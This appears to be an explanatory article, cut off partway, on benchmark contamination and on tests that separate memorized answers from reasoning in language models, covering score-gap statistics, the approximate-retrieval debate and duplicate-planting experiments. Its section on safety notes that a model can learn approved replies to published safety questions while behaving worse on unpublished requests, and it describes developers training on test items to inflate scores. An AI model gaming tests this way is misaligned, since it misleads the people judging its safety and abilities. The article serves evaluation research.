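# Tests that separate memorized answers from reasoning in AI models

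## Memorized answers, reasoning and how tests tell them apart

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers and researchers measure its abilities by giving it questions with known answers and counting how many it gets right. This count is hard to interpret when the questions have been online for years, because the text the model learned from may include both the questions and their answers. The model can then answer correctly either by recalling that text or by working the problem out, and both earn the same mark. Researchers have built various tests to separate the two.

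### How a language model learns

Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, so that the model predicts text better. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training raises the probability of the one that does. In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write this as minimizing the sum, over all positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token. A position adds about 0.69 to the sum if that probability is 0.5, and about 0.01 if it is 0.99.

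A model's training text might include a web page with this problem and its answer, 19: "A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 29 rolls. How many are left?" The training loss falls when the model gives "19" a high probability after the question. It falls by the same amount whether the model's weights now store this one answer or carry out the multiplication and subtraction.

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an idea of the scale because its developers published the training data along with the models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage, pretraining, that used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Most came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages; the rest included academic PDFs, code from GitHub, mathematical papers and Wikipedia. A second stage used 100 billion tokens selected or generated to improve mathematics,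 programming and question answering, and a third used long documents. Post-training then trained the resulting "base model" to follow instructions, using example answers, comparisons of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from the scores. Commercial developers disclose much less. Anthropic (2026) describes the data behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 in a few sentences: public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, among other sources.

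A model's parametric memory is whatever it stored in its weights during training. The context is everything the model receives at test time, including instructions, documents, worked examples and earlier turns of the conversation. The two can contain the same fact or conflicting ones.

Every model also has a training cutoff, the date after which its developers added nothing to the training data. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the documentation page for a model released on September 1, 2026, gives a training data cutoff of June 2026. It also gives a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. The two dates are the same for this model, but when they differ, only the training data cutoff determines whether the model could have seen a question. A cutoff for one part of the data can also mislead. Olmo 3's main web collection ends in December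 2024 and its copy of Wikipedia in March 2023, but its second training stage used pages that the team's crawler collected as late as June 3, 2025.

### Benchmarks and contamination

A benchmark is a set of questions with reference answers and a scoring rule. Three of the best known are MMLU, which has thousands of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects; GSM8K, which has arithmetic word problems much like the baker's; and HumanEval, which has short programming problems scored by running the model's code. Benchmark makers usually publish their benchmarks so that others can repeat the measurements, but this also puts the questions where web crawlers can find them.

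Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close equivalents in a model's training data. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, list four ways it can happen. A crawler may pick up the benchmark's own files from a code repository. It may also collect blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups that discuss the questions. The example answers used in post-training may resemble benchmark items. A developer may also add the items on purpose to raise a score. Blocking the original files does little about the second route because people quickly copy new benchmarks into other repositories, forums and derived datasets, as Al-Lawati and colleagues point out. It also matters whether the training data contains only a question's text or the question together with its answer, a distinction Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025) make in *A Survey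 on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*.

Benchmark items can also enter training data by a less obvious route, through rewritten training sets. Flan, a widely used collection of instructions and answers, consists of benchmark items put into templates. When Ettinger and colleagues searched their second-stage data for benchmark text, much of what they found was in existing collections such as Flan, in some cases as complete validation or test sets. The same team also used a method that most people would regard as legitimate. For each of the 7,500 problems in the *training* set of MATH, a benchmark of harder mathematics problems, they generated 100 similar ones, with the stated aim of improving performance on MATH. In a trial run, the new data raised the MATH score by 13.2 points. This method works even if no test question enters the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026)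 calls this kind of optimization "benchmaxxing" and reserves "benchleaking" for cases where the test items themselves get in. Only benchleaking is contamination in the strict sense, but both can make a score a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

Developers try to filter test questions out of training data, usually by looking for runs of words that a training document shares with a test question. By that measure, rewriting web pages with a language model seems fairly harmless. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that in the worst of its configurations, 5,991 of about 10.5 million generated documents, or 0.057%, shared a run of ten tokens with any test item. This suggests that copying is rare, but the method can miss paraphrases. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that even after the exact questions are removed, reworded versions,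 fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data can still point the model to the answer. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call a reworded item that teaches the solution a semantic duplicate. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, count light rephrasing as contamination but acknowledge that this is debated, since a model that correctly answers a rephrased question may be recalling, reasoning or doing some of each.

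Contamination also doesn't always raise a score. Ettinger and colleagues found all of GSM8K in their unfiltered data and trained one model with it and one without. The model trained without it scored higher on GSM8K. They pass on an explanation from the developers of another open model, that the leaked copies had a different format from the one the test used. Finding a question in the training data therefore shows only that the model could have recalled the answer.

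### From recall to reasoning

A model can answer the baker's problem in at least four ways, which differ in how much they depend on having seen the problem before.

The model may recite "19" because it has stored the question with its answer. If the number of rolls sold changes from 29 to 31, the right answer becomes 17, but a model that only recites will still produce 19.

The model may adapt a stored solution. Its weights hold something like "6 × 8 = 48, 48 − 29 = 19", and it substitutes the new numbers. It gets 17 when the baker sells 31. It goes wrong if, in the new version, two trays burned before the shop opened, because the stored solution has no place for that step.

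The model may apply a procedure it learned from similar problems, as schools hope pupils will after doing exercises. Suppose it never saw the baker problem, but saw thousands of problems in which someone has several equal groups of things and then loses some. It can then handle crates of apples or shelves of books, and probably the burned trays as well, since plenty of problems include an extra subtraction.

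A model may also solve a kind of problem it has not seen before. Suppose the baker sells from one tray at a time, moving on to the next full tray when one is empty, and an apprentice immediately puts 3 fresh rolls on each emptied tray. After 29 sales, the baker has emptied three trays and the apprentice has added 9 rolls, so 28 are left. Someone who has practised only "multiply, then subtract" has to notice that the number of refills depends on the number of sales, and build the calculation from there. Whether the problem is unfamiliar to a model depends on its training data, and with trillions of tokens it is very hard to be sure that the data contained nothing similar.

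Much of what AI models do falls between pure memorization and pure reasoning. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) give the example of "Paris is the capital of France", which a model has to memorize but can use in sentences it never saw. They also removed the components of a 7-billion-parameter model's weights that were most involved in reciting training text word for word. The model got worse at arithmetic and at answering factual questions from memory, but its general logical reasoning and its ability to answer factual questions from a supplied text held up. At least in that model, arithmetic seems to depend on narrow, specialized mechanisms like those used for recitation.

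Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied the middle of the range by examining training data. They estimated which of 5 million training documents most influenced two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, as they answered 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions it almost never did, even when it was somewhere in the documents searched. Instead, the influential documents tended to show how to do that type of calculation, in formulas or code. This looks like the third way of solving the baker's problem. The models already did well on these tasks, which were simple ones such as two-step arithmetic and finding the slope of a line, so the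 result is limited evidence about harder or more unusual problems.

Researchers disagree about whether "range" accurately describes what happens inside a model. *Generalization or Memorization* (2025) holds that memorization and generalization are distinct modes between which a model switches. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that the parts of a model that reproduced memorized answers appeared to include the parts that did the general computation. The dispute has a limited effect on how to read test results, because the four ways of answering differ in which changes to a question make them fail, and a tester can observe this from outside the model under either account.

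### Why the difference matters

Often it doesn't matter whether a model memorized an answer or reasoned its way to it. A person who asks for the boiling point of ethanol just wants the right number. The difference matters when someone uses a score to predict how the model will handle material it hasn't seen, such as a company's own contracts or a bug in new software. A score based on recall will overstate performance there, and Chen and colleagues note that the error carries over into comparisons between models, deployment decisions and policy.

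Test results also inform safety decisions. Anthropic used automated tests, among other evidence, to decide which safeguards against chemical and biological misuse to put on Claude Sonnet 5.5. It treats two dangers separately: helping someone with basic training make a known weapon, and helping to develop a new one, which takes rare expertise and judgment. Recall may be enough for the first, so a memorized answer there is still evidence of danger. For the second, a model that had only memorized the test would look more dangerous than it is. A model can also look safer than it is if it has learned the approved replies to published safety questions but behaves worse on unpublished requests.

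### The idea the tests share

All the tests change something that affects recall but not reasoning, then compare scores before and after. For example, suppose a passage says that construction of the Eiffel Tower began in 1887 and finished in 1889, and a model is asked how many years it took. The model can get the correct answer, 2, by reading the passage or by recalling the dates from training, so the answer doesn't show which it did. If the passage is changed to say that construction finished in 1894, and the question asks for the answer according to the passage, a model that uses the passage answers 7. A model that answers 2 has probably relied on what it stored in training. Any other answer is a different kind of mistake, which is one reason to compare scores over many questions instead of relying on one.

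A replacement must fit the rest of the passage. If the finishing date became 1884, the tower would be complete before construction began, and the question would no longer make sense. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaces the names, numbers and dates in Wikipedia passages, using explicit rules to prevent this. For example, events stay in order, and the parts of a total still add up to it. The new version must also be no harder than the old one, or a lower score may reflect the added difficulty.

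A test that changes a familiar problem detects only the kind of recall that the change disrupts. Changing the number of rolls sold from 29 to 31 exposes a model that recites a memorized answer, but a model that adapts a stored solution still passes. A version in which two of the trays burn may expose the second model too, but it doesn't show whether a model that passes could also solve the version with the apprentice. The field therefore uses many test designs, and passing one of them is weaker evidence of reasoning than it may seem.

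Some researchers plant test questions in training data and measure the effect. Others alter published questions, change the rules of familiar tasks, swap real facts for invented ones, supply the needed rule only in the prompt, or write new questions after the training cutoff. Still others search a trained model for signs that it has memorized a test. In much of this work, "probe" means a test question, as it does here. In research on the inner workings of models, it usually means a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity.

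## What a difference in scores can prove

Most tests for memorization subtract a model's accuracy on unfamiliar counterparts of published questions from its accuracy on the published questions themselves. Memorization affects this difference, or score gap, but so do the model's skill, the difficulty of the new questions and luck. The size of the gap alone therefore can't show whether the model memorized the answers or reasoned.

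### A simple model of the gap

Suppose a model recalls the answers to a share *m* of the old questions and solves the others at a rate *s*. The new questions are exactly as hard and the model recalls nothing on them, so it solves them all at rate *s*. Its accuracy is then *m* + (1 − *m*)*s* on the old questions and *s* on the new ones, and the gap is

*m* + (1 − *m*)*s* − *s* = *m*(1 − *s*).

The factor (1 − *s*) is there because recall only helps on questions the model would otherwise get wrong. For a model that recalls a fifth of the old questions (*m* = 0.2), the formula gives:

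| New accuracy (*s*) | Old accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 52% | 12 points |
| 75% | 80% | 5 points |
| 95% | 96% | 1 point |

All three models have memorized the same share of the questions, but the strongest one shows almost no gap. At *s* = 0.95, even a model that had memorized the whole benchmark would have a gap of only 5 points. This is a ceiling effect, and older benchmarks are prone to it. Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, scored 93% on a sample of GSM8K questions in *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026).

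The formula assumes that a model is as likely to recall hard questions as easy ones. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) holds that easy questions are more likely to appear word for word in training data, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and those circulate less. Suppose a model could solve 75% of all questions without recall, but 95% of the ones it has memorized. The gap is then 1 point instead of 5. If the memorized questions are mostly hard and the model could solve only 30% of them without recall, the gap is 14 points.

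The formula also assumes that recall stops working on the new questions and does no harm there. If the new version keeps the old answer, as a paraphrase does, the memorized answer may still be right, and the gap can shrink to zero. If the answer changes, the model may repeat the old one on a question it could have solved. The shortcut rate is the share of wrong answers that repeat the old one. If the model repeats the old answer on every memorized question, new accuracy drops to (1 − *m*)*s* and the gap is *m*, which is 20 points for the model in the middle row of the table. That model could therefore show a gap anywhere from 0 to 20 points with the same amount of memorization.

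Opoku and Banahene estimated how much recall carries over to paraphrases. They trained four small models, of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, on 100 GSM8K questions and held out another 100 for comparison. Relative to the held-out questions, training raised accuracy by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. Comparing originals with paraphrases would therefore have shown a gap of about 6 points and missed three-quarters of the effect, though the margin of error on that share is wide (50% to 113%). The share may also be quite different for a large model trained on a question once among trillions of tokens, because they leaked the questions in a concentrated dose. They also tested one model on ARC, a multiple-choice science benchmark. Its accuracy rose by 49 points on the leaked questions and 51 on the reworded ones, because the rewording left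 the answer options unchanged, so comparing the two sets would not have revealed the leak.

### When the new questions are harder

A model that has memorized nothing can also produce the middle row of the table, if it solves 80% of the old questions and 75% of the new ones because the new ones are a little harder. The two scores are the same in both cases, so a tester can't tell from them whether the model memorized answers. Opoku and Banahene write the gap as the sum of the advantage from having seen the questions and the gap the same model would show if it had never seen them, but a tester observes only the total.

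The second part can be large. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared original and paraphrased items from four benchmarks. One was HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the right ending for a short passage over several misleading ones. Models used as the clean baseline scored 21 points lower on its paraphrased items, about the same drop as models deliberately trained on the test.

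One remedy is to subtract the gap of a model known to be clean. With this correction, Xiao and Cheng found an average gap of 18.7 points for models trained on the test questions and roughly zero for two models trained only on the benchmark's official training set. Clean models are hard to find, however. Among the 12 models and 11 benchmarks whose dates they compared, 9 of the benchmarks were older than every model. The few models that predate a benchmark tend to be weak, so comparing against them mixes the effects of exposure and ability. *ConStat* (2024) instead compares a model's performance across several reference benchmarks to distinguish an advantage tied to the wording from one tied to the particular questions or to the benchmark as a whole.

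A tester can also write unpublished questions as controls, reword them by the same rules as the benchmark questions, and measure how much the rewording alone changes a model's score. Opoku and Banahene did this with 60 arithmetic and 40 science questions for five open models. They found no sign that the models did better because they had seen the published wording. But the control sets were so small that their decision rule would have detected a true 10-point advantage only 5% of the time on GSM8K (arithmetic) and 11% on ARC (science). With 800 benchmark questions and 200 control questions, it would detect that advantage on GSM8K 58% of the time.

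Sometimes the test settings make a variant harder. In the same tests, Qwen2.5-7B first scored 71% on GSM8K because a limit of 320 tokens cut off many of its answers, and 93% once the limit was raised to 768. The lower limit reduced scores on old and new questions about equally. If a variant had needed longer working, its score would have dropped more, and the difference would have looked like memorization.

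### Chance and the number of questions

A benchmark's questions are a sample of those its makers could have asked, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats this as an ordinary sampling problem. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the accuracy and *n* the number of questions. With 100 questions and 90% accuracy, it is 3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 96%. The difference between scores on two separate sets like this has a standard error of 4.2 points, so a gap must exceed 8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. To detect the 1-point gap in the table's last row, a tester would need roughly 3,300 questions in each set, while GSM8K's test set has 1,319.

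Adding variants of a question provides less information than adding the same number of unrelated questions. A model that can't work out how many rolls are left on a baker's trays will probably also fail when the same problem is about crates of apples. Ten versions each of 100 questions produce 1,000 answers, but if the answers to versions of the same question have a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 182 independent answers.

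Miller reports that the standard error for MGSM, which consists of 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages, nearly doubled once the calculation allowed for related questions. It tripled for DROP, which has many questions about each passage. The usual remedy is to treat a question and all its versions as one unit, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. That paper also cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

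Matched pairs give a more precise comparison from the same number of questions. Suppose each of 200 old questions has one variant, and a model scores 80% on the originals and 75% on the variants. If the tester treats these as two unrelated sets, the 5-point gap has a standard error of 4.2 points and could easily be due to luck. Now suppose the pairs show that the model got both versions right 148 times, both wrong 38 times, only the original right 12 times and only the variant right twice. Only the 14 pairs with different results contribute to the gap. The standard error falls to 1.8 points, and luck becomes an unlikely explanation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing can reveal differences several times smaller when two models answer the same questions. However, pairing does not correct for differences in difficulty, and the HellaSwag items still showed a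 21-point drop even though they were matched pairs.

A model's answers also vary from one run to the next, so it helps to ask each question several times and average the results. In an example from Miller, asking four times instead of once halves the variance of the score, but no number of repeats removes more than two-thirds of it, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test.

### Two mistaken inferences

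A drop in score alone doesn't prove that a model was recalling answers. A re-analysis of GSM-Symbolic, a set of altered GSM8K problems, raised this kind of doubt about the original study. The case for recall is much stronger if the tester makes the same changes to questions the model can't have seen and finds a smaller drop.

A model can also show no drop without reasoning. Its score may be near the maximum, the sample may be too small, or the memorized answer may still fit. The new versions may also be in the training data. Xiao and Cheng studied models whose developers had trained them on a paraphrased test. After the correction for difficulty, these models did 9 points worse on the originals than on the paraphrases, so the usual comparison missed them. Comparing the paraphrases with newly generated questions gave a gap of 33 points.

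Comparing many models at once doesn't remove the problem. When Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models by their scores on the original items and again by their scores on the paraphrases, no model moved more than three places. Rankings do change when only one model has memorized a test, since two models deliberately trained on GSM8K's test questions fell 10 and 17 places. Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination among the public models is mostly uniform and raises all their scores. The stable ranking is good evidence that no model gained much more from memorization than the others, but weaker evidence that memorization raised every model's score, because the ranking would also be stable if none of the models had memorized anything.

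Benchmark papers often leave out information readers need to judge such results. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Only 17.1% used random sampling to choose any of their questions, which is an assumption behind the standard error formula. Most (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. These figures are approximate because reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately, and practice may have improved since 2024.

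Many of these benchmarks tested reasoning, which is hard to define. Bean and colleagues note that GSM8K tests reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as logic, so a wrong answer may reflect a failure in any of the three. When a definition is disputed, they suggest at least stating what the ability is not, for example that repeating memorized answers is not reasoning. Few people would object to that example, but it is harder to decide whether adapting and combining memorized material counts as reasoning.

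### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, who works on AI planning at Arizona State University, thinks that language models mostly don't reason. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024), he describes what they do as "approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns stored records exactly, a language model rebuilds something like what it has stored, word by word, and mixes pieces together. It can therefore produce a solution that nobody has written before without having worked it out. Kambhampati compares this to the interview question "Why are manhole covers round?", which may once have tested analytical skill but now mostly shows whether the candidate has practised interview questions.

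This view doesn't depend on contamination in the strict sense, and it can explain why a model copes with changed numbers. It also extends to newer "reasoning models", which write out long working before they answer. These models are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores their final answers. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) argues that this training gradually compiles "reasoning into retrieval", so that the model directly produces what once took trial and error. This would explain why the models have improved so much in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

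A model's written working doesn't refute the view either. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that when Kambhampati's group replaced a model's correct working with wrong or irrelevant text, the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. In *Thinking to recall*, Gekhman and Herzig (2026) found that written working also helps models answer simple factual questions that need no steps, partly because the model first writes down related facts that make the right one easier to recall.

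People reason with learned procedures too. A pupil doing long division follows a method she was taught, but she still has to see that the problem calls for division, set it up and carry it out correctly. Most people would call that reasoning. Ruis and colleagues found that how-to documents influence models' mathematical answers, which is consistent with models using learned procedures in a similar way. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, argue that a model that imitates thinking out loud, tests the steps and revises them is doing a form of reasoning, although its lack of common sense and experience of the world makes it brittle. Kambhampati holds that a reasoner must be able to establish that a shortcut is correct, as well as find one that works.

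This dispute is partly about what "approximate retrieval" means. If the term covers every use of learned procedures, however flexibly a model combines them, no test result could count against the view that models rely on approximate retrieval. The view is testable only if there are tasks where retrieval should fail and reasoning would succeed.

One such test changes the names in a problem. Blocksworld is a puzzle about moving blocks, one at a time, to turn some stacks into others. If a tester replaces the names of the objects and actions with unrelated words, the logic stays the same but the problem no longer looks like the examples in the training data. Kambhampati and colleagues report that GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary problems and 1 of the disguised ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 587 ordinary problems and 317 disguised ones. Renaming makes no difference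 to conventional planning programs.

Newer models' scores have fallen much less. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems of eight types, some with hundreds of blocks, and tested models before and after replacing the names with random strings. GPT-5 solved 205 problems with the original names and 152 with the random strings, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and 231. The best conventional planner solved 234. Gemini's written working showed that it often recognized four of the eight types despite the new names. Yet it solved 7 fewer problems in those four types and 7 fewer in the other four, so recognition doesn't seem to explain its success. The lower scores don't prove that the models were retrieving memorized answers either, since random strings may be harder to keep track of.

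Another test is to make the problems larger. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave Gemini 3 Pro increasingly large Blocksworld problems for which they could calculate the shortest plan. A model that combines remembered fragments should produce more wasteful plans as the problems grow. Gemini found shortest plans for problems with more than 100 goal blocks. It also found them when the researchers disguised the puzzle as an abstract graph problem, though it began to fail at around 90. However, the paper also reports that the model solved about 58% of these problems but only 21% optimally.

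The researchers then put two goal blocks in each stack, so the usual routine of clearing a stack and moving its one goal block was no longer enough. The model solved about as many problems as before, but its plans were 25 to 35% longer than necessary. It seems to have learned a good procedure for one kind of problem and used a cruder one when that procedure didn't fit. That would be more than retrieving a plan, though it falls short of working out the best method from the rules.

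Problems with no solution come closer to Kambhampati's standard, because the model has to establish that no plan could work. Kambhampati and colleagues report that early reasoning models often gave impossible plans for such problems, with long justifications. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that another well-known set of negative results, from Apple, reflected a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have.

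In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. The model can't have recalled a published solution, because there was none. Kambhampati doesn't dispute the achievement, but thinks newer models owe their progress mostly to more examples and better training signals, not to learning general algorithms. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, suggests judging a system by whether it can apply an algorithm reliably, a standard that doesn't depend on the word "reasoning".

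## Experiments that plant test questions in the training data

A score gap is hard to interpret mainly because the tester doesn't know what the model saw in training. Researchers can remove that uncertainty by training two copies of a model themselves and adding test questions to the data of only one, so the copies differ only in their exposure to those questions. They can also search a model's training data if its developers have published it. Cost limits both approaches, so the models in these studies are much smaller than the ones most people use.

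Yang, Chiang and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023). They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on paraphrased or translated test questions, which the usual filters did not detect. Learning the content of the questions, without seeing their original wording, raised the model's scores on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval to roughly the level of GPT-4.

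In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined whether such training also teaches more general skills. They used puzzles in which the solver must work out which characters are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. After fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples), models solved the training puzzles almost perfectly but often failed when the researchers changed a puzzle slightly, which suggests memorization. But the models also got better at puzzles they had never seen. Since memorization and transferable skill grew together, evidence of one is not evidence against the other.

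### Finding reworded questions in real training data

Spiesberger and colleagues combined the two approaches by searching Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates and then training models on duplicates of their own. One duplicate they found matches an exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. The task is to write a function that flattens a nested list, turning a list that contains other lists into a single list. The benchmark's solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists, while the document in Olmo 3's training data uses a function that calls itself. The two programs have little text in common, but a model that has learned either one can solve the exercise.

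The search covered a 1% sample of the data from Olmo 3's first two training stages and all of its post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. An embedding model turned each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content had vectors pointing in similar directions. The researchers used these vectors to compare every benchmark question with every text and kept the most similar 0.1%. From these they took 100 candidates per question from each of five datasets.

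Two texts with similar vectors can pose different problems. For example, two exercises about sorting lists may need quite different solutions. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, therefore checked whether the training text in each pair posed the same task as the test question or a broader one that included it. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, rechecked the accepted pairs.

The search found semantic duplicates for all the MBPP problems and for 76% of the 468 problems from CodeForces, a site for programming competitions. Easy CodeForces problems were more likely than hard ones to have a duplicate.

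The researchers checked the first judge against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It recognized at least 96% of the plain restatements, but when the training problem was broader than the test problem, it missed 30% of the CodeForces duplicates and 17% of the MBPP ones. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that weren't duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their figures are lower bounds, but each question has 100 chances to produce a false match. At a 5% false-match rate, a question with no duplicates would get at least one false match more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰).

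The MBPP result holds despite this objection, because the judge accepted about 40% of the sampled candidates, far more than errors of that size would produce. The CodeForces figure is less certain because a typical problem had only a few matches. The judge accepted none of the CodeForces pairs that the researchers had labelled as merely related or unrelated, but they had checked only 23 of each.

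The 100% figure means that a correct answer on MBPP is no evidence that the model can solve a problem it hasn't seen before. It doesn't show that anyone leaked MBPP, because the exercises are so elementary that almost any large collection of code will include them. A model that learned to flatten lists from a tutorial has still learned a real programming skill.

The researchers also ran the duplicates they had found through the filters that developers have described in their model releases. The table gives the share of duplicate pairs that each filter removed.

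| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (shared run of 50 characters) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3 (shared run of 13 tokens) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

The filters fail because they look for shared text. A training document about a gardener who plants 6 rows of 8 tulips and loses 29 to deer contains the whole solution to the baker's problem but shares no long run of words with it. Deleting every document with a similar vector wouldn't work well either. Between 15% and 40% of the candidates with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the vectors point in the same direction) were not duplicates, and many real duplicates scored below 0.8. A trained classifier may do better. Two open models that the researchers fine-tuned on the judge's verdicts agreed with the judge on 95% and 97% of new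 pairs, though they would presumably repeat its mistakes too.

### Training on half of a benchmark

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original questions from both halves. From one benchmark, MuSR, they used 250 murder mysteries with two suspects each. A program builds each mystery from a tree of facts about motive, means and opportunity, and a language model turns the tree into a story. The researchers could therefore make semantic duplicates by writing a new story from the same tree, or by first changing branches that didn't affect the solution. The other two benchmarks were ZebraLogic, which has logic puzzles in which the solver fills in a grid from clues, and MBPP.

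For each benchmark, they also tested the model on a related one as a control. If training on MuSR makes a model better at detective stories in general, its score should also rise on TrueDetective, another set of mysteries. They use the term "shallow generalization" for a gain that appears on the unseen half of a benchmark but not on the control. The table shows accuracy in percent, with one version of the semantic duplicates for each benchmark.

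| Benchmark | Before | Exact duplicates: seen / unseen half | Semantic duplicates: seen / unseen half | Control, before and after semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 87.5 / 87.9 | TrueDetective: 28.3, 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 | ARC-Challenge: 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | HumanEval: 55.3, 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model gained more than 20 points on the mysteries it had trained on and just as much on those it hadn't. If a tester unaware of the training generated 125 new mysteries with the same program and compared the model's scores on the new and published ones, they would find no gap. The model would score about 88% on both, although it scores 66% without this training. New questions rule out recall of particular answers, but a model can still score higher on them because it trained on questions of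 the same type. A high score on new questions therefore doesn't by itself show a general ability.

Accuracy stayed between 65% and 69% when the researchers trained on the non-duplicate texts most similar to MuSR, so the topic alone doesn't explain the gain. Part of the gain seems to come from imitating a better solver. The training examples included worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, and when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote them instead, the gain from exact duplicates fell from about 21 points to about 16. The model may have learned a sound way of weighing suspects, or habits that work only on stories from this program.

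Two of the three controls meant to distinguish these possibilities are weak. Olmo 3 scores 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test is too hard to show a modest improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and there is little reason to expect practice with logic grids to help with those. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend controls from the same domain on which the model scores well above chance. HumanEval comes closest to meeting that standard, and its score rose by almost 12 points after training on semantic duplicates of MBPP, so in that case the generalization was not shallow by the researchers' own definition. The evidence that gains spread to the unseen half of MuSR is strong, but the evidence that such gains don't extend beyond the benchmark is much weaker.

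Exact duplicates of MBPP had a different effect, raising accuracy by 17 points on the exercises the model had trained on, by only 2 on the rest, and not at all on HumanEval, which is the usual pattern for memorization. The model may have had to learn what several different programs for the same task had in common, whereas with identical copies it could store one answer. The ZebraLogic results are harder to interpret. Semantic duplicates barely raised accuracy, and one heavily altered version lowered it by about 9 points. Many of the "unseen" puzzles were also not new to the model, because Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data already contained about half of the test puzzles word for word, an error its developers have since fixed.

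Spiesberger and colleagues also discuss the objection that this matters little in practice, because a model trained on every common kind of task can be very useful even if it generalizes poorly to new kinds. They accept that covering the common tasks is a reasonable aim, but a score then measures how well the training covered the test and may not predict how the model performs on tasks the training missed.

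### How much exposure it takes, and when

The models in those experiments trained only on duplicates, whereas real training data is mostly about other things. The researchers used MBPP to estimate a realistic proportion of duplicates. The candidates were the most similar 0.1% of texts, and about 40% of the sampled candidates were duplicates, so about 4 texts in 10,000 are duplicates of any given problem (0.4 × 0.001). To apply this rate to MuSR, they made four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries and put these 500 examples into a set of 10,000 ordinary post-training examples. They trained three base models on this mixture and on a clean set of the same size, going through the data ten times.

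On the 125 mysteries without duplicates, the exposed versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3.5-9B finished 11.4 points ahead of the clean ones, and the exposed version of Qwen3-8B finished 9.9 points ahead. The Olmo 3 result is the least reliable, because the two versions were level after five passes and more than half of the final difference came from the clean model falling from 57.4% to 51.0%. The exposed version of Qwen3.5-9B was already 12.6 points ahead after five passes.

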